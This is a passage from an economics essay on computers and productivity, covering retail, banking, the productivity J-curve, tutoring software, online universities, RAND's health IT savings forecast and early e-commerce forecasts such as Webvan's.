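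McKinsey emphasises imitation more than replacement. Wal-Mart's competitors raised productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999 as they copied its large stores, warehouse methods and links to suppliers. The two accounts are compatible, since an established chain can copy Wal-Mart by opening big stores and closing small ones.

Computers account for only part of the acceleration in retail productivity growth. Almost half of the measured gain in general merchandise came from customers buying more expensive goods. A cashier can sell a $30 shirt as quickly as a $15 one, so output per worker rises when shoppers feel richer and choose the more expensive shirt. Online shopping played almost no part, because it made up 0.9% of retail sales in 2000.

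### Hotels, banks and brokers

Hotels and retail banks spent heavily on IT in the same years, but their productivity growth slowed. Hotels built central reservation systems that let customers find out at once which branches had rooms. Banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999. Both collected large amounts of customer data that they had not yet found a use for. Like other industries, they also had to replace old programs that could not handle the date change in 2000, which kept them running but added nothing to output.

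The banks' aims are part of the explanation. Gabriela Olazabal, who wrote McKinsey's banking study, says in Enterprise Apps Today's *Despite Banks' IT Spending, Productivity Gains Lacking* that banks designed many of their investments after 1995 more to increase revenue than to cut labour costs. When one bank wins customers from another with a better website, the industry as a whole gains none.

Measurement may be another part of the explanation. Official output figures leave out the benefit to customers of being able to check their bank balance at midnight. Bresnahan and Yin (2017), in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, make this point about cash machines, which did some of the tellers' work but also let people withdraw money when the bank was closed or far away. Employment of tellers did not fall. McKinsey's researchers concluded that counting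 the extra convenience would not have reversed the slowdown in banking.

Computers raised productivity more at stockbrokers than at banks because they could do a broker's main job, which is to change the record of who owns what. By the end of 1999 about 40% of individual investors' trades were online, up from almost none in 1995, and the same number of front-line staff could handle ten times as many trades online. Rising share prices accounted for half of the industry's measured productivity jump, so part of the gain disappeared when the boom ended.

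McKinsey found strong or growing competition in all six leading sectors. Intel launched faster chips sooner because its rival AMD was catching up, and new licences for radio frequencies brought more mobile phone companies into the market. Forecasters who ranked industries by what computers could do for each one usually did not consider whether competition would force firms to change.

### Computers with and without new ways of working

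Industry averages do not show the differences between firms that bought computers, so Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) studied individual firms. They asked several hundred large American companies how they organised work, including whether teams managed themselves and whether workers decided their own pace and methods. They combined the answers with records of each firm's computers, staff and output from 1987 to 1994.

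Firms with more computers tended to give their workers more say and to employ more skilled people, and computers raised output more in firms that did both. In an earlier paper using similar data, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms with many computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without decentralising could do worse than firms that did neither.

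In one of their cases, a manufacturer of medical products installed computer-controlled machines that could switch quickly from one product to another. The workers had learned over many years that stopping a machine was wasteful, so they kept making long runs of a single product, and the firm got almost nothing for its money. Managers then moved the machines to a new site with young workers who didn't have the old habits. This worked so well that the managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

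A survey taken at one point in time can't fully rule out that better-run companies are simply good at both computing and delegation. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2003 study of 527 large firms gives more support to the idea that reorganisation takes time. When they compared changes over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, as ordinary equipment would. Over five to seven years, the effect was up to five times as large. A plausible reason is that firms spend those years redesigning jobs and procedures, which adds to the effect but does not appear in the computer budget.

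Bresnahan and Yin describe this redesign as a chain of co-invention, in which each step makes another possible. For example, a supplier first lets its business customers check order status online. After a year or two, a customer has a record of which suppliers deliver on time and can write a program that helps its purchasing staff choose among them. That program would not have been possible at the start because the data did not exist. Software for programmers and engineers usually advances faster because its inventors do the same kind of work as its users and know what is needed.

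### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) argue that not counting spending on this redesign as investment distorts the productivity statistics. Measured productivity first falls and later rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and it takes ten of them off production to redesign its procedures around a new computer system. Measured output falls to 90 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new procedures are worth as much as the ten units the firm gave up, its true output is still 100.

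The next year, the ten workers return to production and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises from 90 to 110, or 22%, although the firm makes only 10% more than it did before the project. That 10% took ten worker-years of labour. If the firm had bought a machine instead, statisticians would have counted it as capital and credited it with part of the extra output. They don't count the new procedures as capital, so they credit all of the extra output to total factor productivity.

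The size of the error for a whole economy is roughly:

measured growth of total factor productivity − true growth = (share of income that the uncounted asset earns × growth of that asset) − (uncounted investment as a share of output × growth of that investment)

Early on, firms spend more on reorganisation every year but gain little from it, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the spending levels off while the new procedures go on earning money, so measured growth is too high. The distortion is greatest when spending on reorganisation is changing quickly. If firms always spent a similar share of their output on it, the two errors would largely cancel out.

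Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures implied, once they corrected for the uncounted investment that accompanied computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment from the stock market, where computer capital adds more to a firm's value than the equipment alone is worth. This method can mislead when investors misjudge that value, as many did in 1999.

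In *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, Susanto Basu and John Fernald tested the same idea without share prices, using American industry data for 1987–2004. Industries that had built up more IT in the 1990s tended to have faster total factor productivity growth after 2000. Once they controlled for this, industries that were increasing their IT use after 2000 tended to have slower productivity growth at the time. A J-curve would produce both results, but a simpler explanation is that firms need several years to learn to use what they have bought. In either case, a forecaster who looked at productivity soon after the purchases would have underestimated the industries with the largest gains ahead.

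### Two objections

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, questions whether computers' effect on productivity was delayed. He applies the same accounting method to steam in Britain and to electricity and information technology in the United States. For each, he adds up the growth that came from investing in the new equipment and from improvements in making it. For electricity, he also includes an estimate of the wider gains in factories.

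| Technology and period | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States, 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| IT, United States, 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| IT, United States, 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| IT, United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

On these figures, IT was already adding more to growth when Solow wrote than electricity had added over 30 years. Part of the difference comes from how statisticians measure prices. If a new computer costs the same as the old one but is twice as powerful, American statisticians count its price as half the old one's, which makes investment in computers look larger. They made no such adjustment for electric motors. Crafts estimates that without the adjustment, the figure for IT would be a little less than 0.2 points lower,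 about equal to electricity's. He thinks the real puzzle is why economists had expected more so soon.

Growth accounting is good evidence against the claim that computers had done nothing, but weaker evidence that they made other industries more productive. It assumes that investment in computers earns a normal return, so a hotel's reservation system adds to computers' measured contribution to growth whether or not it saves any labour. If the system is useless, the loss appears as slower growth in total factor productivity. Crafts accepted that the wider productivity gains from computers were missing. In the 1920s, such gains made up 0.7 of the 0.98 percentage points that electricity contributed to growth, and he thought that IT had probably not yet matched them.

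*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors, raised a different doubt by examining narrowly defined American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. Across manufacturing as a whole, industries with more computers appeared to have grown more productive, but most of that gain came from the industries that make computers. Without those industries, heavy computer users had no lasting lead over other manufacturers, and any lead they had gained by the late 1990s did not grow afterwards. Where output per worker did rise faster among heavy users, output was falling and employment was falling faster.

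Falling output is hard to reconcile with a successful new technology. If computers had cut a manufacturer's costs, it should have been able to lower its prices and sell more. Falling output is also hard to reconcile with the J-curve, which predicts the largest measured gains after the investment is over. The study doesn't refute the findings of McKinsey or of Triplett and Bosworth, because it does not cover shops, warehouses or brokers, where they found most of the acceleration in productivity growth. But its results do make the gains in those trades poor evidence for what computers did in other industries.

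### What a forecaster could have seen

Retail was the easiest of the leading sectors to foresee. By 1987 scanners had been in use for 13 years, and Wal-Mart's rapid growth was public knowledge. It was harder to predict how quickly its competitors would copy it or close. David and Wright identified the right equipment in 1999, although the acceleration was already under way. They expected future gains to come from scanners, hand-held devices and linked networks built for particular tasks, rather than from additional general-purpose desktop computers.

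McKinsey's 2001 report also forecast which sectors' productivity growth would speed up next. The researchers looked for industries in which a large firm was growing by more than 30% a year, as Wal-Mart had in the early 1990s, or in which regulators had recently opened the market to more competition. They tested the first rule on 1990–1995 data, and it picked four of the six sectors that later sped up, missing telecommunications and securities. It also picked several that did not speed up. For 2001–2005, the two rules together pointed to software, film and other media, insurance, banks, other lenders, pharmaceuticals and utilities.

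The researchers did not expect these sectors to change national productivity growth much, and forecast that output per hour would grow between 1.6% and 2.5% a year. It grew about 3% a year, even though businesses cut their IT spending in 2001 and 2002. Media had made the list because of fast-growing firms, including AOL Time Warner, which lost almost $100 billion in 2002.

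## Computers in schools and hospitals

Schools and hospitals were not among the six sectors behind the productivity acceleration of the late 1990s, although forecasters had predicted for decades that computers would change both. The predictions were reasonable, since teachers and doctors spend much of their day collecting and passing on information. Nearly every American school and hospital now has plenty of computers, but neither sector has become visibly cheaper to run.

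### A tutor for every child

Psychologists built teaching machines before electronic computers existed. In the 1920s Sidney Pressey of Ohio State University made one that asked multiple-choice questions and moved on only when the pupil chose the right answer. B. F. Skinner of Harvard promoted another in the 1950s. The 1964 RAND panel expected schools to use sophisticated teaching machines widely before 1980. Silberman (1966), in *Technology is knocking at the schoolhouse door*, quoted a school superintendent who called public education "the last great stronghold of the manual trades".

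According to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*, the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes opened a laboratory for computer teaching in 1963 with IBM's help. Three years later, he predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle".

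Part of Suppes's evidence came from a primary school near Stanford. Each of its eight classrooms had a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, connected by telephone line to the university's computer. Each child used it for five to ten minutes a day, usually answering 20 arithmetic questions. A child who got more than 80% right moved up a level the next day, and one who got less than 60% right moved down. In a six-day test on the laws of arithmetic, the share of correct answers rose from 53% to more than 90%, while the average time fell from 630 seconds to 279. That test had no comparison group, though he reported that early comparisons with other classes looked impressive.

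Under the school's timetable, each child got ten minutes a day at a teletype, far less time than a private tutor would give. For a class of 30, that added up to five hours, so one teletype was busy for most of the school day. Giving every child an hour a day would have required six teletypes in each classroom.

Suppes thought the main obstacles were in teaching. Nobody knew the best order in which to teach arithmetic, or how to use a child's past answers to choose the next question. He also admitted that the only programs able to understand a child's own questions were simple prototypes. Software that could do this across most school subjects arrived with the chatbots of the 2020s, more than 50 years later.

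For about the first 20 years, schools had too few computers for the forecast to come true. Larry Cuban, a historian of education, reported in *Oversold and Underused* (2001) that American schools had one computer for every 125 pupils in 1981, every 18 in 1991 and every five in 2000. But teachers did not use the machines much once they had them. Summing up national surveys in 1999, Cuban wrote that of every ten teachers, fewer than two used computers in class several times a week, three or four did so about once a month, and the rest never did. For the book, he studied schools in Silicon Valley, where a lack of money or enthusiasm was unlikely to explain low use. In two well-equipped high schools, most teachers seldom or never used computers in class, though many prepared lessons on them.

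Cuban argues that teachers had good reasons for what they did. They taught five classes a day in periods of about 50 minutes, had to cover the exam material, and could not rely on the machines to work. Suppes had warned in 1966 that reliability mattered as much in schools as in aeroplanes.

Schools also look after children while their parents work. If a program taught the year's mathematics in half the usual time, the school would still need an adult in the room until the end of the day, so it couldn't cut its wage bill as a factory could if it halved the time for a job. The pupils may benefit from using the time saved to learn something else. American public schools had about 22 pupils per teacher in 1970 and about 15 in the early 2020s, so they were using more labour per pupil.

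Dan Goldhaber and colleagues (2022) found that pupils whose schools taught remotely for much of the 2020–21 pandemic year fell further behind in mathematics than pupils taught in the classroom, and that the gap was widest in poor areas. Schools had set up remote teaching in a hurry, so the finding is weak evidence about well-designed software. It is better evidence that many children need someone in the room to keep them working.

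### Tutoring programs do work in trials

Schools changed slowly even though some teaching programs raised test scores in controlled evaluations. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher (2016) reviewed 50 such evaluations of "intelligent tutoring systems", programs that follow a pupil's steps through a problem and give hints. The median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. Gains depended heavily on the test. They averaged 0.73 standard deviations on tests that researchers or teachers had written to match the lessons, but only 0.13 on standardised tests, which would move the same pupil to about the 55th percentile.

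Larger trials also found gains. RAND researchers led by John Pane (2014) randomly assigned 147 American schools either to use an algebra course built around a tutoring program or to carry on as before. They found no gain in the first year. In the second year, high schools with the program gained 0.20 standard deviations, which suggests that teachers needed a year to learn how to use it. In Delhi, Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian (2019) used a lottery to give pupils free places at after-school centres with a tutoring program. After about four and a half months, pupils who won places were 0.37 standard deviations ahead of those who did not in mathematics and 0.23 ahead in Hindi. The centres also provided group teaching by a human assistant, so the software may not account for all of the gains.

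The Delhi pupils went to the centres to use the program, whereas most pupils with access to such software barely use it. Schools are among the leaders in adopting computers but far behind in how intensively they use them. In 2021 about 90% of American school district leaders told Education Week that they had a device for every middle and high school pupil. Yet when Laurence Holt examined studies of popular mathematics programs for Education Next in 2024, he found that only about 5% of pupils used them for as long as the suppliers recommended.

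Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who helped create the children's programming language Logo, thought that trials of this kind made too little use of the computer. *Logo Book Draft* compares them to an engineer who hitches an eighth-of-a-horsepower motor alongside four strong stallions and, after a year of statistics, announces a significant difference. Papert wanted schools to rethink what children learned, much as factory owners had to rethink their buildings before they gained much from electric motors. Few schools tried this, so nobody has good evidence on how much more they would have gained.

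### Universities without campuses

In March 1997 the management writer Peter Drucker told Forbes, "Thirty years from now the big university campuses will be relics." In the interview, posted online as *Drucker Says "Universities Won't Survive"*, he said that the cost of higher education had risen as fast as that of health care, with no visible improvement in quality, and that universities could already deliver lectures by satellite or two-way video for much less. The Christian Science Monitor's *Every university has e-learning in its future* reported that the forecast had rattled a few college presidents and left most unmoved, but that companies were now selling online courses to adults who wanted to study at home.

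The forecasts returned once video was cheap and nearly everyone had a fast connection. In *Disrupting Class* (2008), the business scholar Clayton Christensen and two co-authors predicted that half of American high-school courses would be online by 2019. In 2012 newspapers gave heavy coverage to "massive open online courses", free university courses that anyone could join. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist, had taught one of the first, on artificial intelligence, in the autumn of 2011, and then founded a company, Udacity. He told Wired that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education.

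The high-school forecast was clearly wrong. In 2017–18, only 21% of American public schools offered even one course entirely online. Drucker's forecast, which runs to March 2027, will almost certainly be wrong too. American colleges had 14.5 million students in 1997, 21 million in 2010 and 18.6 million in 2022. In 2022, 4.9 million students took all their courses remotely. The other 13.7 million attended a campus at least some of the time, slightly fewer than the total enrollment in 1997.

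Completion rates for the open courses were low from the start. About 160,000 people signed up for Thrun's course and about 23,000 (14%) finished it. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) studied the open courses that MIT and Harvard ran between 2012 and 2018, and found that about 3% of participants in the final year completed their course. Completion rate is a harsh measure, because signing up was free and many people only wanted to look. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46% finished.

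The gap between completion rates of 3% and 46% partly reflects the determination of people willing to pay. It also suggests that a large part of what universities sell is the credential, together with deadlines and the company of other students. Employers knew what a Stanford degree meant but could infer little from a free course's certificate. Georgia Tech tested the value of a degree in 2014, when it began to offer its master's in computer science online for about $7,000. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais (2019) compared applicants just above and below the admission cut-off and found that most of those admitted would not otherwise have studied for another degree. The programme therefore added students, many of them in mid-career, and took few from campuses. The researchers estimated that it would raise the annual number of Americans earning master's degrees in computer science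 by about 7%.

Drucker was right about the cost of delivering a lecture. William Bowen and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 605 students at six public campuses to either an ordinary statistics course or a mostly online one with a weekly class. Both groups learned about the same amount, but the mostly online group spent about a quarter less time. A university could in principle use such courses to cut its fees. But applicants see a university's name and campus long before they learn anything about its statistics teaching, so a cheaper course attracts few extra applicants.

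### How RAND reached $81 billion

The most influential forecast about computers in hospitals came from RAND in September 2005. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, estimated that the United States could save more than $81 billion a year if doctors and hospitals replaced paper charts with electronic records. An electronic record system stores a patient's history, lets the doctor order drugs and tests on screen, and warns of dangerous drug combinations.

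The team first collected published studies of what electronic records had done in particular places, such as cutting the time nurses spent on paperwork. It then scaled these effects up to the whole country, on the assumption that 90% of doctors and hospitals would adopt the systems over 15 years. The result was $77.4 billion a year in greater efficiency:

| Source of saving | $ billion a year, by year 15 |
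|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | 34.7 |
| Nurses' time | 13.7 |
| Cheaper or fewer drugs outside hospital | 11.0 |
| Everything else | 18.0 |

Avoiding harmful drug reactions added about $4.5 billion, bringing the total to about $82 billion. The team's estimated cost of adoption looked small by comparison, at $98 billion for hospitals and $17 billion for doctors' practices over the whole 15 years.

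The team's estimate depended heavily on treating studies that had found no benefit as signs of poor or unfinished implementation. For example, a 2005 study had found that computerised ordering created new kinds of medication error, and the team assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid them. This explanation is defensible for any single hospital, since poor implementation is common. But if every bad result is attributed to bad implementation, no evidence can lower the estimate, and it no longer reflects what a hospital with average implementation skill would achieve.

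Hillestad and colleagues wrote that their figures showed what could happen if systems exchanged data and health care changed to suit them, and were "not predictions of what will happen". They also compared health care with the industries that had gained most from computers in the 1990s. Those industries had strong competition on cost and quality, integrated systems and a leading firm that drove change. The team said that health care mostly lacked these features, which are close to the conditions McKinsey had found in retail. Others then repeated the $81 billion figure without the conditions attached to it. Five companies that sold or used health technology, including the records supplier Cerner, had sponsored the work.

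Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) reported that companion papers in the same issue of the journal questioned RAND's findings. In *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, advised against using the figure to judge legislation. It objected that RAND had left out unfavourable results and had measured savings against adoption in 2004, as though nobody would buy a system without a new law. Hillestad replied that the estimate might even be conservative because it left out benefits such as more efficient billing, according to KFF Health News' *CBO Finds Health Information Technology Unlikely To Generate Significant Savings*.

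### Who pays and who saves

Both sides agreed that the savings would not go to the people who had to buy the systems. RAND calculated that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, would receive about $23 billion of the yearly savings and private insurers about $31 billion, together 70% of the total.

RAND assumed that a new system would cut a medical practice's output by 15% for three months. A doctor in private practice who brings in $400,000 a year would therefore lose $15,000 before paying for any equipment. Suppose the system then prevents 100 repeat tests a year at $200 each. If a separate laboratory would have done the tests, the insurers save $20,000 and the doctor saves nothing. If the doctor would have done them in the office, the insurers still save $20,000, but the doctor loses that much income. (The doctor's income and the test figures are invented.) The Congressional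 Budget Office pointed out that a doctor who does tests in the office might do better to buy more testing equipment.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, does not have this problem because it runs both the insurance plan and the hospitals, and its doctors work for it. When its doctors replaced some office visits with telephone calls and e-mail, it kept the savings. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, also reported lower costs and better care from its electronic records.

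Payment rules explain the behaviour of doctors' practices better than that of hospitals. Since 1983 Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, based on the diagnosis, so a hospital that sends a Medicare patient home a day early keeps the money it saves. Hospitals therefore had a reason to want shorter stays, the largest saving on RAND's list. But the country saves money only if the hospital then closes wards or employs fewer nurses. If it fills the empty bed with another patient, its income rises and so does the insurers' total bill.

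### What the 2009 law bought

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act in February 2009, as part of its response to the recession. From 2011, the government paid hospitals and doctors who installed a certified electronic health record system and used it in approved ways, such as recording a set list of patient data. Those without one by 2015 faced a 1% cut in their Medicare payments, rising to 3% over three years, according to *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing*. The government paid out more than $30 billion in incentives, about a quarter of what RAND had expected adoption to cost.

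The table shows the results from ONC, the federal office for health technology. The last column, from *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026), counts hospitals that could send patient summaries electronically, receive them, look up records held elsewhere, and add what they received to their own system.

| Year | Hospitals with electronic records | Office doctors with electronic records | Hospitals exchanging data in all four ways |
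|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% | no figure |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% | no figure |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% | 23% |
| 2018 | 98% | 82% | 46% |
| 2022 | 99% | 84% | 70% |
| 2024 | 99% | 91% | 76% (2025) |

ONC changed its definition of an electronic record during the period, so small changes in the figures mean little, but hospital adoption rose far too much after 2010 for the change in definition to explain it.

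To test whether hospitals would have bought the systems without the payments, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the money with 851 that were not (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017). The share of eligible hospitals adopting each year rose from 3.2% before the payments to 14.2% after, while the share of ineligible hospitals rose from 0.1% to 3.3%. The increase was about 8 points a year larger among eligible hospitals, which is the estimated effect of the payments. The true effect could be somewhat smaller, because the ineligible hospitals were mostly specialized ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, which may have had less use for the systems.

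Data exchange came much later than electronic records, because hospitals had little reason to want it. In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, Kellermann and Jones (2013) compared the records to frequent-flyer cards, which tie a customer to one airline, when patients needed something more like a bank card that works in any machine. In 2023, 71% of hospitals had outside information available when treating a patient, but only 42% reported that their clinicians routinely used it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital interoperability by the numbers*.

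### Savings and doctors' time

In January 2013, Kellermann and Jones of RAND re-examined the $81 billion forecast and found that it had not come true. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use, and hospitals' failure to change how they worked. Insurers still mostly paid for each service, and many suppliers designed their record systems mainly to document care and bill for it. RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013) noted that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast.

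That last comparison proves little, since spending would have grown with or without computers. The reassessment also came early, when only 27% of hospitals had even a basic system by the figures Kellermann and Jones used, and the full savings in the original forecast were not due until about 2018. By then 98% of hospitals and 82% of office doctors had electronic records, compared with the 90% that RAND had assumed for each. Evidence from later years and from long-standing users is therefore a fairer test.

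Leila Agha (2014) found that hospitals' bills to Medicare rose by about 1.3% after they adopted health information technology, with no savings even five years later and little effect on death rates. David Dranove, Shane Greenstein and two co-authors (2014) studied thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009 and found that costs rose at first everywhere. Costs fell after three years at hospitals in favourable places, such as cities with many skilled computer workers, but were still higher after six years elsewhere. This fits the idea of co-invention, which Greenstein had earlier studied in mainframe users. Most of the hospitals in both papers chose to buy the technology before the government subsidised it. Hospitals that bought it only because of the subsidies presumably expected less benefit, so their results are unlikely to be better.

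Some spending rose instead of falling as forecast. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) quotes a New York Times analysis that found hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes for emergency patients. Software that prompts doctors to record every small service makes those services easier to bill, so Hillestad's "more efficient billing" benefited hospitals at insurers' expense.

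Computers have most clearly disappointed in saving doctors' time. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 doctors, who spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. Brian Arndt and colleagues (2017) found that family doctors in a Wisconsin health system spent nearly six hours of an 11-hour day working in electronic records. Doctors also wrote notes before computers, so these figures do not show how much time the systems added.

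A. Jay Holmgren and colleagues (2021) compared hospitals in the United States and abroad that used software from the same supplier. American clinicians spent about 90 minutes a day actively using it, and those in other countries about 58. The difference suggests that American billing and documentation rules add to the time, although suppliers set up their systems differently for each customer and patients differ too.

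There are signs that care is slowly improving. Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) found that death rates among Medicare patients were slightly higher at first in hospitals with more electronic functions, then fell as the systems matured. Hospitals may be following something like the J-curve, though lower death rates are a different benefit from the one RAND priced. Adler-Milstein said in 2017 that the subsidies might not feel like money well spent yet, but would in a decade.

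## The internet and commerce, 1995–2010

On 27 February 1995 *Newsweek* printed "The Internet? Bah!", an essay by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had been online for twenty years and thought people were overselling the network. The 1995 Blog's *'The Internet?* (2015) quotes him answering "Uh, sure" to the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. He also doubted that shoppers would order from online catalogues or buy airline tickets over the internet, according to Elon University's database of early predictions. He wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and that the internet had no salespeople and no trustworthy way to send money.

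Stoll described 1995 accurately but assumed conditions would stay the same. Bill Gates of Microsoft took the opposite view in *The Road Ahead*, published that November. Its chapter "Friction-Free Capitalism" predicted that buyers and sellers would find each other directly. Quartz reports that Stoll later called his essay a "howler", and it credits Gates with a good description of the smartphone.

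Stoll and Gates both wrote about commerce as if it would change all at once or hardly at all, but travel agents lost their airline commissions within seven years, while shops kept nearly all their trade for much longer. Online sales were 0.6% of American retail sales at the end of 1999, according to the Census series in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), and still only about 4.5% in 2010. In the late 1990s the British economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, called internet shopping "a rather minor novelty", which fairly described its size for another decade. The share was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts it at nearly 18% in the third.

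### Trillions between businesses

Consultants expected the internet to change trade between businesses the most. In February 2000 GartnerGroup forecast that online trade between businesses would grow from $145 billion worldwide in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, as Datamation's *GartnerGroup projects worldwide B2B e-commerce market to soar to $7.29 trillion* (2000) reported. This fifty-fold rise would have required trade to more than double every year. After the crash in internet shares, Gartner cut its 2004 forecast only to $6 trillion, according to Pinsent Masons' *B2B e-commerce to reach $8.5 trillion in 2005*. MediaPost's *B2B Better Than Not 2B* (2001) lists other forecasts of worldwide online trade in 2004, ranging from $963 billion to $4 trillion.

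The American forecasts are easier to check because the Census Bureau began to measure online sales. The results below come from its *E-Stats* for 2004. E-Commerce Times' *Forecasters Fuel Feeding Frenzy on B2B Projections* reports the Boston Consulting Group's forecast. The other two forecasts are from the research firm Forrester, in *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* and *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*.

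| Forecast for the United States | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group: trade between businesses, 2003 | $2.8 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Forrester: trade between businesses, 2004 | $2.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Forrester: sales to consumers, 2004 | $184 billion | $71 billion |

The table makes Forrester's forecast for businesses look more accurate than it was. Forrester counted only orders placed over the internet, whereas the Census Bureau counted orders over any network. Much of the trade went through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which firms' computers exchange orders in a standard format, often over private networks older than the web. Wholesalers, excluding manufacturers' own sales branches, sold $452 billion over networks in 2004, 85% of it through EDI. The other $68 billion was about 2% of their total sales. If manufacturers had the same split,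 which the Bureau did not measure, only about $270 billion of trade between businesses met Forrester's definition, a tenth of the forecast. The true figure was probably higher, because some EDI had moved onto the internet by then.

The table slightly overstates the error in the consumer forecast. Forrester's $184 billion included airline tickets and share dealing, which the Census Bureau does not count as retail. Goods that needed delivery made up $132 billion of it, according to strategy+business' *The last mile to nowhere*. That is a little more than double the comparable Census figure of about $60 billion, which excludes cars.

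Forrester also expected 53% of online business trade to pass through "eMarketplaces", websites where many buyers and sellers would meet in auctions and exchanges. These would let business partners "switch allegiances without cost". The big American carmakers announced the most famous of these sites, Covisint, in February 2000, and had sold it off in pieces by early 2004. A car factory needs the same seats from the same supplier every day, on time, so it gains little from an auction among strangers. Suppliers had even less reason to join a market that existed to push their prices down. Switching was also expensive, since each new partner's system had to work with the firm's own. In *The Future Of Europe's Online B2B Trade*, Metcalfe, Meringer and Méndez (2002) of Forrester blamed the slow growth on firms still being busy with their internal systems and with connecting them to their partners'.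 They nevertheless expected the online share of European business trade to rise from 2% to 10% in two years.

Forrester's ranking of industries was also a poor guide. Forrester expected marketplaces to matter most in computing and electronics, shipping and warehousing, and utilities, and least in heavy industry and aerospace. In 2004, makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment sold the largest share of their output online (52%), followed by drinks and tobacco firms (47%) and clothing makers (26%). The two rankings measure different things, since Forrester's covered where online trade would take place and the Bureau's covered how much of all trade was online. Still, the leading group had a few very large buyers and long-standing electronic links to suppliers, and forecasters could have counted those links in 2000.

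Online trade between businesses reached the size Forrester had forecast, but three years late and mostly on the older networks. Manufacturers shipped $1.86 trillion of goods ordered online in 2007, 35% of their total shipments, according to the Census Bureau's *E-Stats* for that year. Even if wholesalers had sold no more online than in 2004, the combined total would have been about $2.7 trillion, the amount Forrester had forecast for 2004.

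### Why groceries lagged books

Forecasters also had high hopes for online groceries. Jupiter Communications expected Americans to spend $3.5 billion on them in 2002, according to Buyouts' *Webvan Financing Brings Web Grocers Home*, and the research firm IDC expected more than $8.8 billion by 2004, according to InternetNews' *Webvan Moves to Expand Reach*. Forrester was more cautious and thought full-service online grocers would struggle to reach the necessary scale and change shoppers' habits, according to a case study from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school.

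The best-funded of these grocers, Webvan, opened its website in June 1999. Less than two months later, investors valued it at more than $4 billion, while Winn-Dixie, with over 1,100 supermarkets, was worth $6 billion. Webvan built automated warehouses that it expected to halve the labour cost of picking and packing, according to strategy+business. SupplyChainBrain's *Webvan* describes how each would handle 8,000 orders a day at an average of $103, or about $300 million a year. Customers chose a 30-minute delivery window and got free delivery on orders of $50 or more.

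The table compares a book order with a Webvan order from the end of 1999 and another from the end of 2000. Webvan's order values and gross profits (what remains after paying for the goods) come from InternetNews' *Webvan* and *Webvan Reroutes Business Model*. The delivery cost assumes three deliveries an hour, $9 an hour for the van and $30 an hour for the driver. The driver's rate is within the range that a finance professor gave The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001). The van cost, delivery rate, book margin and picking costs are invented.

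| | Books | Groceries, late 1999 | Groceries, late 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | $50 | $81 | $112 |
| Gross profit | $12.50 | $15 | $30 |
| Delivery fee from the customer | $5.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Picking and packing | −$3 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Delivery | −$5.50 | −$13 | −$13 |
| Left to pay for everything else | $9.50 | −$8 | $7 |

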